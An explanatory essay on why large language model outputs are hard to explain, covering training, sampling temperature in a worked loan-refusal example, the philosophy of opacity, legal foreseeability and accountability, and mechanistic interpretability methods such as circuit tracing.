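# Why the decisions of large language models are hard to explain, and what that means for foreseeability and accountability in law

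## How a language model produces an answer and what explaining it would mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. The assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies and professionals also use these models in healthcare, finance, education and law (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). When a model's output influences a decision about a person, that person may want to know the reasons for the decision.

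A language model calculates its output using billions of numbers that an automatic procedure set during training, and nobody wrote any of them as a rule. This makes the output hard to explain. The problem is usually called opacity, which means that the people concerned cannot find out or understand why a system produced an output. Researchers disagree about its source. Some think it is inherent in these models, some expect research into the models' inner workings to remove it, and others see it as a choice made by developers and the institutions that use the models. The dispute matters in law because courts ask whether somebody could have foreseen a harm and who is accountable for a decision.

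### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most are whole words, but rarer words are split into several tokens. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens, without its spelling.

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each token's list, so "bank" has different numbers after "river" than after "deposited money at the". The model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine which information attention mixes into each list, and how much. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and about 405 billion weights.

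The weights come from practice at predicting text. The training procedure takes a stretch of existing writing, has the model compute a probability for every possible next token, and checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. Barolo's illustration is the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might give 8% to "participants" and 6% to "women". If the text does continue with "participants", the model incurs a penalty of −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. Had it given that word 50%, the penalty would have been about 0.7. Summed over the whole body of text, the quantity to make small is

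$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

where θ stands for all the weights together and x for the tokens. For every weight, the procedure works out which small change would lower the penalty, makes that change, and moves on to more text. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the amount of text as 1 to 20 trillion tokens.

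Students in a first course on machine learning often have to program the training procedure themselves. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) uses this point to distinguish the training of a network, which is transparent, from the trained network, which is not. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) disputes that training is transparent, arguing that the learning process has an opacity of its own, besides the opacity of the predictions. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish the procedure from a particular run of it. Anyone can read the procedure, but reading it does not explain why one run, over trillions of tokens, ended with these weights and no others.

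After this training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, without further training, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

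Developers train a language model to follow instructions in stages. They start with examples of instructions paired with good responses, using much the same next-token penalty as before. In the feedback stage, human annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher on that prediction. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly. Lambert stresses that feedback applies to the whole response, whereas the earlier training works token by token, and that the predicted preference is at best a stand-in for what the developers want. The preferences are not always the annotators' own either, because, as Ziems and colleagues note, a project manager or client with authority over them often chooses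 which values to favour.

In this second phase, a developer may want the model to treat applicants fairly and may write guidelines for annotators saying so. Training turns these guidelines into a very large number of small adjustments to the model's weights. This matters to someone seeking an explanation because afterwards no line in the model states the developer's aim or shows how it applies to a case.

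### Scores, temperature and the draw

When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed. The model processes all the text so far and arrives at a final list of numbers for the last position, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 by Krishnamurthy's figures. Every token in the vocabulary has a learned list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, together with a learned constant in Krishnamurthy's version, and the sum is that token's score. A formula with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

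$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator covers the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator or user can set. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) gives the same formula for networks that sort inputs into classes, with T normally set to 1. Dividing the scores by a smaller T widens the gaps between them and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, while a larger T narrows the gaps and spreads probability more evenly.

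Suppose a lender uses a model to process loan applications, and at the decisive point the model must write either "refuse" or "approve". Each word is a single token, and every other token has a negligible probability. For one application, the score of "refuse" is 2.0 and the score of "approve" is 1.5. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 4.48, so the probability of "refuse" is 7.39 / 11.87, or about 0.62, and that of "approve" is about 0.38. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4.0 and 3.0 before the exponential, and the probabilities become about 0.73 and 0.27.

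The model's calculation ends with these probabilities, and a separate step then picks a word. If this step uses sampling, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and writes "refuse" if the number is below 0.62. Suppose 100 people submit identical copies of this application.

| How the software picks the word | Probability of "refuse" | Expected refusals out of 100 | Chance that two identical applicants get different answers |
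|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.73 | 73 | 39% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.62 | 62 | 47% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 0.56 | 56 | 49% |
| Always the highest score | 1 in effect | 100 | 0% |

The expected figures are averages. At temperature 1, most batches of 100 would contain between 53 and 72 refusals, and nothing in the applications would distinguish the people refused from the people approved.

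*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that changing the temperature never changes which option is most likely. The setting therefore makes no difference to a program that uses only the top choice. In this example, though, the system refuses about eleven more people in every hundred when the temperature is lowered from 1 to 0.5, and it refuses everyone if it always takes the highest score, even though the weights and the applications stay the same. Someone at the lender or its software supplier chose that setting or left it unchanged.

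*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) compares this randomness to a simulation with a fixed seed, the starting value for the pseudo-random numbers. Running the same model with the same text, settings, numerical environment and seed produces the same output. A lender that logged all of these could in principle reproduce a refusal. But most outside customers do not control all of them, and small numerical differences on the supplier's servers can change the probabilities before the draw.

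Real outputs run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. After each pick the software appends the new token to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next position from the longer text, until it produces a marker that ends the answer or hits a length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal calculate, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of only 20 tokens. Early picks steer later ones. If "refuse" comes first and a paragraph of reasons follows, the model computes every word of that paragraph from a text that already contains "refuse"; had the draw gone the other way, the paragraph would have continued from "approve". Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text, before the final answer, and then the draws that matter may fall well before the decisive word. (Whether such text reflects what caused the answer is an empirical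 matter that researchers test separately.)

The same steering has larger effects in what Hydari and Iqbal call agentic systems, where software turns the model's text into actions such as looking up an account or issuing a credit. Their recurring example is a customer-support system that receives the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it checks the account first, and in a third it recommends passing the customer to a human. A full explanation of what happened to that customer would have to cover the state of the database and the tools as well as the model.

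### Who cannot see what

Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can reproduce the scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and print every multiplication along the way. A neural network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense, as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes, but it is still largely unintelligible, because the expression as a whole can't be interpreted in terms of the things it is about. The 2.0 is a sum of thousands of products, none of which has a label such as "income" or "missed payment".

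*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its elements that are relevant to knowledge. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so a system can be opaque to an applicant and clear to an engineer, or opaque this year and clear the next. The useful question is always who does not know which elements of the process.

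Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, divided the causes into three kinds in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, and much of the later literature builds on her division. All three apply to the lender's model at different points.

*Secrecy* arises when a company or state agency keeps the workings of a system to itself, to protect its business or to avoid scrutiny. The developer of a proprietary language model keeps its weights and most details of its training data private, so the lender that rents access cannot inspect them. The lender in turn may not tell the applicant which model it uses, what instructions it added or what temperature it set. Müller calls the applicant's position shallow opacity, in which the institution could find out more but says only that "the system has decided". Disclosure removes this secrecy, but developers differ in how much they disclose. Barolo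 distinguishes proprietary models from open-weight ones such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data stay undisclosed, and from the few fully open projects, such as OLMo 2, that also release data, code and training logs.

*Lack of technical knowledge.* Reading code and working with models are specialist skills. If the lender gave the refused applicant the model's weights, the applicant would not understand the decision any better, and neither would most judges. Education helps, and so do experts who can examine a system on other people's behalf.

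*The scale and character of machine learning.* Even if the developer publishes everything and the applicant hires the best engineer available, the engineer still faces hundreds of billions of numbers that no person chose and that work only in combination. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) states that the way a model predicts the next token "is not generally understandable by humans". Neither disclosure nor education removes this form of opacity. It makes language models a special case, since banks kept secrets and used statistics that customers could not follow long before language models existed.

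Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it but fail to, because they lack the skill or because it has too many nodes and connections to examine. Time can also be an obstacle, because a developer that retrains its model every few months may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle when no human, whether developer or user, can understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that large language models are opaque in both ways.

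Wood and Rebera's case for opacity in practice is hard to dispute, but their case for opacity in principle is weaker than the label suggests. They argue that machine learning sets part of the program without anyone overseeing the process, so nobody necessarily knows which parts of the result came from human input and which from patterns in the data. This shows that nobody knows at the outset, but leaves open whether somebody could find out. One of the causes they list is mathematics that people do not know "(yet)", but an obstacle that research might remove does not make understanding impossible in principle. Müller uses a separate term, deep opacity, for opacity that even an expert analyst making every effort could not remove. People who call opacity inherent and people who study the inside of models disagree about whether language models are deeply opaque, and calling a model "opaque in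 principle" in Wood and Rebera's sense does not settle that disagreement.

### Four things people ask for

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation", which covers several different requests. Müller draws the most important line with a refused credit card. A customer who asks "why?" may get an answer in terms of causes, but what the customer wants is a justification, an answer in terms of reasons that would make the refusal right. Atakishiyev and colleagues draw another line, within the causal answers, between explaining a model's inner workings and explaining one particular output. Together with the practical wish to know what to do differently next time, this gives four requests:

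- the causal mechanism, meaning the steps inside the system that led from the application to the word "refuse";
- the factors that mattered, meaning which parts of the application pushed the result and how strongly;
- the change that would have altered the result;
- a justification, meaning reasons that make the decision correct under the rules or standards that apply.

The invented loan application, with a few more invented details, shows how much these differ. The form lists an income, a postcode and one missed payment in the past year. The lender's published policy is to refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past year. The software sampled at temperature 1 and drew 0.50, which is below 0.62, so the applicant got a refusal.

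An engineer with the weights and the log can supply the causal mechanism in the sense of a complete, accurate record of every multiplication, the two scores, the temperature and the draw. This record would be extremely long, and the applicant could search it for years without learning whether the postcode affected the result. When researchers speak of finding a model's mechanism, they usually mean a shorter description of the computation that a person can follow, which the record does not contain.

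The engineer can find which factors mattered by changing the input. Deleting the missed payment lowers the score of "refuse" from 2.0 to 1.9 and its probability from 0.62 to 0.60. Deleting the postcode instead lowers the score to 1.2 and the probability to 0.43. The postcode therefore mattered far more than the missed payment, and the engineer can learn this without knowing how the model used it. This finding explains the refusal but does not justify it. If postcodes in that city correlate with ethnicity, the finding is a reason to suspect unlawful discrimination.

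Finding a change that would have altered the result can take even less knowledge. The lender's adviser tries the form again with 3,000 more in yearly income, gets a probability of 0.48 for "refuse", and reports that at the same draw of 0.50 this applicant would have had a loan. The advice is usable, and the adviser need not know that the postcode outweighed the income. But the result also depends on the random draw used in sampling. At a draw of 0.30 the higher income would have changed nothing, and at a draw of 0.70 the original application would have been approved. A different random number is therefore also a correct answer to what would have made the difference, but no applicant can act on that answer and few would accept it.

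The lender can still justify the refusal, because its policy excludes anyone who missed a payment in the past year and this applicant missed one. Yet the missed payment barely affected the score, and the software would have approved the same applicant in 38 of 100 draws. The justification is sound under the lender's rules but explains almost nothing about what caused the output.

Human officials are in a similar position. A loan officer isn't expected to explain a decision by describing her neurons, and the reasons she gives may not be what moved her. Müller notes Zerilli and colleagues' argument that people who demand full transparency from machines apply a double standard. He adds that, for now, institutions need the humans who rely on a system to be able to explain their own decisions. But a loan officer who cites the missed payment has usually weighed it herself, whereas in the example,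 somebody at the lender finds a fitting rule after a draw has already produced the word.

### Three terms from the law

The legal questions about opaque models turn on two kinds of foreseeability and on accountability.

Negligence is the part of private law that makes people pay for damage they cause through carelessness. One of its tests is foreseeability, which asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Wood and Rebera remark in passing that a system's opacity can make using it negligent when the system's unpredictability is likely to lead to dangers that users can foresee.

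The rule of law requires decisions to be foreseeable, which means that people can tell in advance, to a reasonable degree, how the law will be applied to them. If a public office ran the invented model at temperature 1, an applicant who knew everything about the model could still say only that the chance of refusal was 62%.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to justify a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The lender therefore has to answer for its refusals whether or not anyone can explain how the model arrived at them. The answer it must give depends on which of the four requests applies under the law.

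## The view that no short explanation exists

Some researchers think that no account of a large language model can be both accurate and short enough to understand. As in the loan example, a record of every multiplication is too long for anyone to use. These researchers think any summary of that record will be wrong about some of what the model does. They don't expect better research tools to change this, because the model needs all that detail to work.

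### What a summary leaves out

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the commentary site AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that no short explanation of an advanced model's behaviour exists. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a model's outputs by identifying the computations inside it that cause them. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The weights are at least a billion times larger. If a paragraph did capture the model's behaviour, they reason, developers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same work. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have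 been solved long ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott grant that researchers can compress a model by keeping its main features. But much of a model's complexity handles cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and compression loses those cases. Suppose someone summarises the lender's model as "it refuses people with low incomes in certain postcodes". That might be right for 95 applications in 100 but wrong for an applicant whose income is low only because she is on parental leave. Risks often arise in unusual cases like hers, so an inspector who relied on the summary could miss them.

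Some skills are harder to summarize than others. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) contrasts this with Go, where nobody knows a short list of rules for playing well. A Go manual leaves out much of what a strong player needs, however many rules it gives. Lillicrap and Kording think that most knowledge of the world resembles Go in this way. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle yields these facts, so a model that can discuss balloons has to store them.

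They also cite attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs. Researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the smaller networks either. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) offers more hope for condensed descriptions, because only certain sets of weights work and these may share a few essential properties. However, it notes that the training data are not compact.

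Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts the argument into mathematics. He treats the model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it. The complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest computer program that computes f. Rao's theorem is that

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x,$$

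where c is a constant that depends only on the machine used for measuring. The proof takes a few lines. If g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, and then f could not have needed a longer one.

The theorem is sound but proves less than it seems to. It guarantees only that the explanation and the model will differ on at least one input, which might be a string of gibberish that no applicant would submit. The limit also depends on K(f), not the size of the file, and there is no general method for computing K(f). If the model has learned regularities in the data, K(f) could be much smaller than the file. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from that expectation, arguing that models handle new data to the extent that they have learned structure in the world, which takes fewer bits to describe than the observations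 themselves.

Rao also shows that an explanation of one region of inputs can be accurate there and much simpler than an explanation of the whole model. The refused applicant doesn't need an explanation that also covers poetry and tax law. One line might correctly describe how the score changes among applications close to hers. Complexity is therefore a strong objection to certifying a whole model from a summary, but a considerably weaker objection to explaining one decision.

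### Steps that nobody can survey

Another argument for the view concerns the process of calculation. Müller borrows his definition of opacity from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Humphreys called the condition epistemic opacity and distinguished a stronger form, essential epistemic opacity, in which a person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements of the process. He argued that most computer simulations run through calculations so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them.

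The same holds for a language model. To score one token, Llama 3.1 405B carries out roughly one multiplication for each of its 405 billion weights. A person who checked one multiplication per second, day and night, would need about 12,800 years to check the multiplications for a single token, such as "refuse".

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* gives the contrasting example of the mathematical tables that France commissioned during the Revolution, when it adopted the decimal system. Many human computers each did one small step of this large calculation without understanding the whole, but the mathematician in charge could in principle check every step.

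In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) applies Humphreys's idea to language models and adds a time limit. He describes a process as opaque when the responsible person cannot survey the steps from input to output in time to use the knowledge. He writes that neither users nor engineers can currently do this for a language model, and he doubts that they could always do it afterwards. His main worry is what happens after a failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators use the flight recorders and the wreckage to work out what went wrong and prevent a repeat. Language models have no equivalent, so an organisation that builds a language model into its procedures will find it harder to learn from its mistakes.

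The comparison with aircraft is only partly right. A lender with a complete log can rerun a refusal as often as it likes, changing one detail each time, and a crash investigator can't do that with a crash. But a recording of the model's internal activity would be harder to interpret than a flight recorder's data. A flight recorder stores quantities that engineers already understand, such as altitude and airspeed, whereas the model's recording would consist of billions of unlabelled numbers.

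In a comment on Schliesser's post, Kenny Easwaran suggested that relying on a language model is opaque in much the same way as relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, replied that a government can send an auditor to find out why its officials reached a decision, but no known auditor can do this for a language model. Officials may misremember or lie, but an auditor can compare their answers with their files and with each other.

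### Weights without an author

Schliesser's argument would apply to any sufficiently long calculation, including one that people had programmed step by step. Language models are also hard to explain because nobody wrote their weights. If the lender had used a rule-based system, which applies rules that people wrote and can read, its code might contain the line "refuse if missed_payments > 0". A reader could see from the name "missed_payments" what the quantity is, and from the whole line what the programmer wanted. If the program then refused someone who had never missed a payment, the reader could recognise the error by comparing the result with the programmer's intention.

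Nobody writes the weights of a language model by hand, so they do not record a programmer's purpose. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Those lines express what the programmers wanted the training to do, while the millions of weights are only the result of that training. *The Story So Far* describes language models with the common phrase "grown, not built". Even a more skilled reader would not find an author's purpose in the weights. This fits the broader claim of Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of the person looking.

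Still, the lack of a designer makes explanation harder but not impossible. Nobody designed the human heart, yet physiologists can explain how it pumps blood. They had to guess what each part did and test their guesses by experiment. Researchers who study a model's weights have to work the same way, which is slow, and they may find parts that match no concept people have.

### Testing in place of explanation

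People who accept these arguments draw different practical conclusions. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn instead of what they have learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour "top-down" research on patterns of activity across many neurons, the small computing units of a network, and want developers to set safety objectives and check directly whether a model meets them. The usual advice for an institution that must now decide whether to use a system is to judge it by its tested behaviour. The institution tests the system on cases with known answers, measures the errors, and uses it only for tasks on which it did well.

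Defenders of this advice often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They accepted these treatments because trials showed that they helped. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this theory was false. On this reasoning, a hospital that rejects an accurate diagnostic system because nobody can explain it puts patients at risk for an explanation that might be wrong. Critics answer that a less accurate system can sometimes lead to better outcomes if doctors can interpret it.

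The comparison works well for a system with one narrow task, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The inputs are all of one kind, and there are few possible answers, which specialists can check. If such a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen photographs, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.1%, provided that later photographs come from the same kinds of patients and cameras.

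A test of a model has to match how the model will be used. In one well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. A test on past records would not have revealed this danger, but a trial of that admission policy might have.

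The comparison fits a general-purpose language model much less well, because the model accepts any text. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible messages. A random sample can be informative about a very large population, but nobody can draw a random sample of what people will type next year. Users bring new tasks, and some deliberately search for wording that makes the model fail. Patients do not change their bodies to make a drug fail, although bacteria that evolve resistance are a close parallel. A supplier may also update a model after the lender has tested it, whereas a drug keeps the same chemical composition.

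How far testing can replace explanation therefore depends on how the institution uses the model. If the lender sends the model a form with fixed fields, accepts only "approve" or "refuse", and repeats its tests after every update, its position is fairly close to that of a doctor prescribing lithium. If it lets the same model talk freely with customers about their debts, a good test result is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in the next conversation.

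### Short laws for large systems

The best objection to this view comes from physics. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody could list their movements. Yet Boyle's law describes the air accurately in one line: at a constant temperature, halving the volume doubles the pressure. A system with a huge number of parts can therefore have a short and accurate description, as long as the description uses the right quantities. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a complete record of every molecule in a glass of water would be "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature.

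Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that neural networks have laws of this kind too. Researchers can measure every weight at every moment of training, so in their opinion the obstacle is complexity and not opacity. Their main example is the loss, the average penalty a model incurs when it predicts text it has not seen before. For models of similar design, the loss depends in a predictable way on just three quantities: the computing power used in training, the amount of data and the size of the network. When size is the limiting factor, the relation has the form

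$$L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha},$$

where N is the number of weights and α is a constant that researchers measure. If α were 0.1, every doubling of the network would lower the loss by about 7%. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise recommends the methods that physicists developed for systems with many interacting parts.

Lillicrap and Kording anticipated the comparison with gases and rejected it for brains, which they think resemble trained networks in this respect. The atoms of a gas are all alike, so swapping two of them changes nothing, and they soon lose any trace of their past. A brain cell may be unique and may carry the effects of experiences as far back as birth. The weights of a trained network aren't interchangeable either. Swapping two large blocks of weights in the lender's model might stop it from producing sensible text.

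The laws also leave the applicant's question unanswered, because the loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, and two models with the same loss could treat her application differently. Similarly, the temperature of the air fixes the distribution of its molecules' speeds but not the speed of any particular molecule. Simon and colleagues write that the theory they expect will mostly describe coarse averages and will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. An applicant who asks whether her postcode counted against her is asking about both meaning and a single case.

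This reply succeeds against the laws that researchers have found so far, but it does not apply to every higher-level description. Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere. Meteorologists can still explain why it rained in one town on one afternoon by pointing to a cold front, which is a higher-level pattern. Only research on the internal workings of language models can establish whether they contain patterns that can likewise explain a single output, and researchers who trace the computations inside models report having found some.

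## The view that explanations can be extracted from inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think that a trained model already contains the explanation of its outputs. If some of the steps between input and output correspond to recognisable concepts, researchers can find them, label them and describe how one leads to the next. In the loan example, the description might be that the postcode on the form activates a pattern corresponding to "poor neighbourhood", which raises the score for "refuse". This would be far shorter than the record of every multiplication, and the applicant could follow it.

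In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that the structure a network learns from its data implicitly explains its outputs, and that researchers can extract this explanation. Researchers can also repeat every experiment exactly and alter any number inside the network, which no biologist can do with a cell.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

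Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation as one that meets four conditions. It must explain the model, meaning the network that turns text into probabilities, rather than the software around it. It must refer to things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. It must trace the causes from input to output without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

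The first condition leaves out sampling, the random draw that selects the output from the model's probabilities. Even a perfect mechanistic explanation would show the refused applicant only why "refuse" had a probability of 0.62, not why it was drawn.

An explanation can also predict every output correctly and still be wrong about how the model produced it. Suppose a model computed its decisions on past applications mainly from postcodes, but the rule "refuse anyone who missed a payment" happened to match all of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this rule *behaviourally faithful*, because its outputs match the model's. They reserve the term *explanatory faithfulness* for explanations whose intermediate steps also match the activity inside the model, layer by layer. Mechanistic interpretability aims for explanatory faithfulness.

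This approach assumes that people can understand the concepts a model uses. A model might instead rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its outputs but which no human could understand, even with help. They call the opposite assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the model's behaviour, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider at least the weak form necessary for the field to succeed, but they call it a conjecture and offer "no arguments for the truth" of it. They therefore explain what an extracted explanation would be, but only experiments can show whether models contain explanations that people can understand.

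### Separating mixed concepts

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a large set of neurons that process each token's list of numbers. Most of these neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. If one neuron responded only to missed payments and another only to postcodes, researchers could read the model's activity almost directly. The usual explanation for the mixture, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

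The problem shows up in an invented model that has only two neurons to represent three concepts. A low income activates the first neuron, a poor postcode activates the second, and a missed payment activates both. If only the first neuron is active, the applicant has a low income. If both are active, she may have missed a payment, or she may have a low income and a poor postcode.

Sparse coding methods separate such mixtures by assuming that only a few concepts are relevant to any piece of text. Here the method would treat two active neurons as a missed payment, because that takes one concept instead of two. The assumption is reasonable for language, since a sentence about a loan is rarely also about rabbits and rhyme, but in this example it would record a missed payment for someone who had always paid on time. Real models have thousands of neurons with many degrees of activity, which should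 make such exact confusions rarer.

These methods find patterns called features, which researchers label by reading the passages of text in which each feature is most active. A label alone does not show that the model uses the feature as the label suggests, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests, proposed by Jacqueline Harding in 2023, for whether a pattern represents a property such as "missed payment". The pattern must correlate with missed payments, removing it must make the model worse at tasks that depend on them, and inserting it must make the model more likely to treat a clean record as one with a missed payment.

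### From features to a tested explanation

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a four-step method that uses features to trace how a model produced a single token. The researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

They first train a second network to imitate the neurons of the original model, using features instead. Training makes this quantity small:

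$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here y^ℓ is the output of the neurons in layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the features' approximation of it. The activity of feature i is a_i, and W_i is the set of learned numbers that determine how that feature affects its own layer and later ones. The first sum penalises inaccurate approximation and the second penalises active features. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the approximation less accurate.

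For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token. Replacing the neurons with the features and leaving attention unchanged gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a smaller research model with 18 layers. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts, meaning those where the original gave its prediction a probability of at least 80%.

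The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it cannot explain the original's outputs on its own. The second step adapts it to one prompt. The researchers copy the original's attention patterns for that prompt and add a correction wherever the features imitate the original inaccurately. These corrections guarantee that the adapted version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the matching output is not evidence that the features match the original's intermediate steps.

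The third step is to draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An arrow from one node to another has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where a_s is the activity of the first node and w is the strength of the connection between them. If a "missed payment" feature has an activity of 2.0 and its connection to a "credit risk" feature is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that feature. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can start at the output and work backwards.

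Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles until the diagram is small enough to read.

This graph describes the adapted replacement, so the researchers finish by testing it on the original model. They suppress a group of features in that model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

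*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to a medical question. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "visual disturbances". The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that were also active in the graph as alternatives.

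This experiment supplies a mechanism that a doctor could follow and identifies the factors that mattered most. A similar experiment changed which state capital the model named. But the medical prompt described textbook symptoms. In another case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two likely diagnoses or arrived at a good question some other way.

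### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of the method because researchers can check a feature against every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They then traced how the model answered 36 + 59.

One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path works out only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, and from there to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In the last layers the two results combine, and 95 gets the highest score. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

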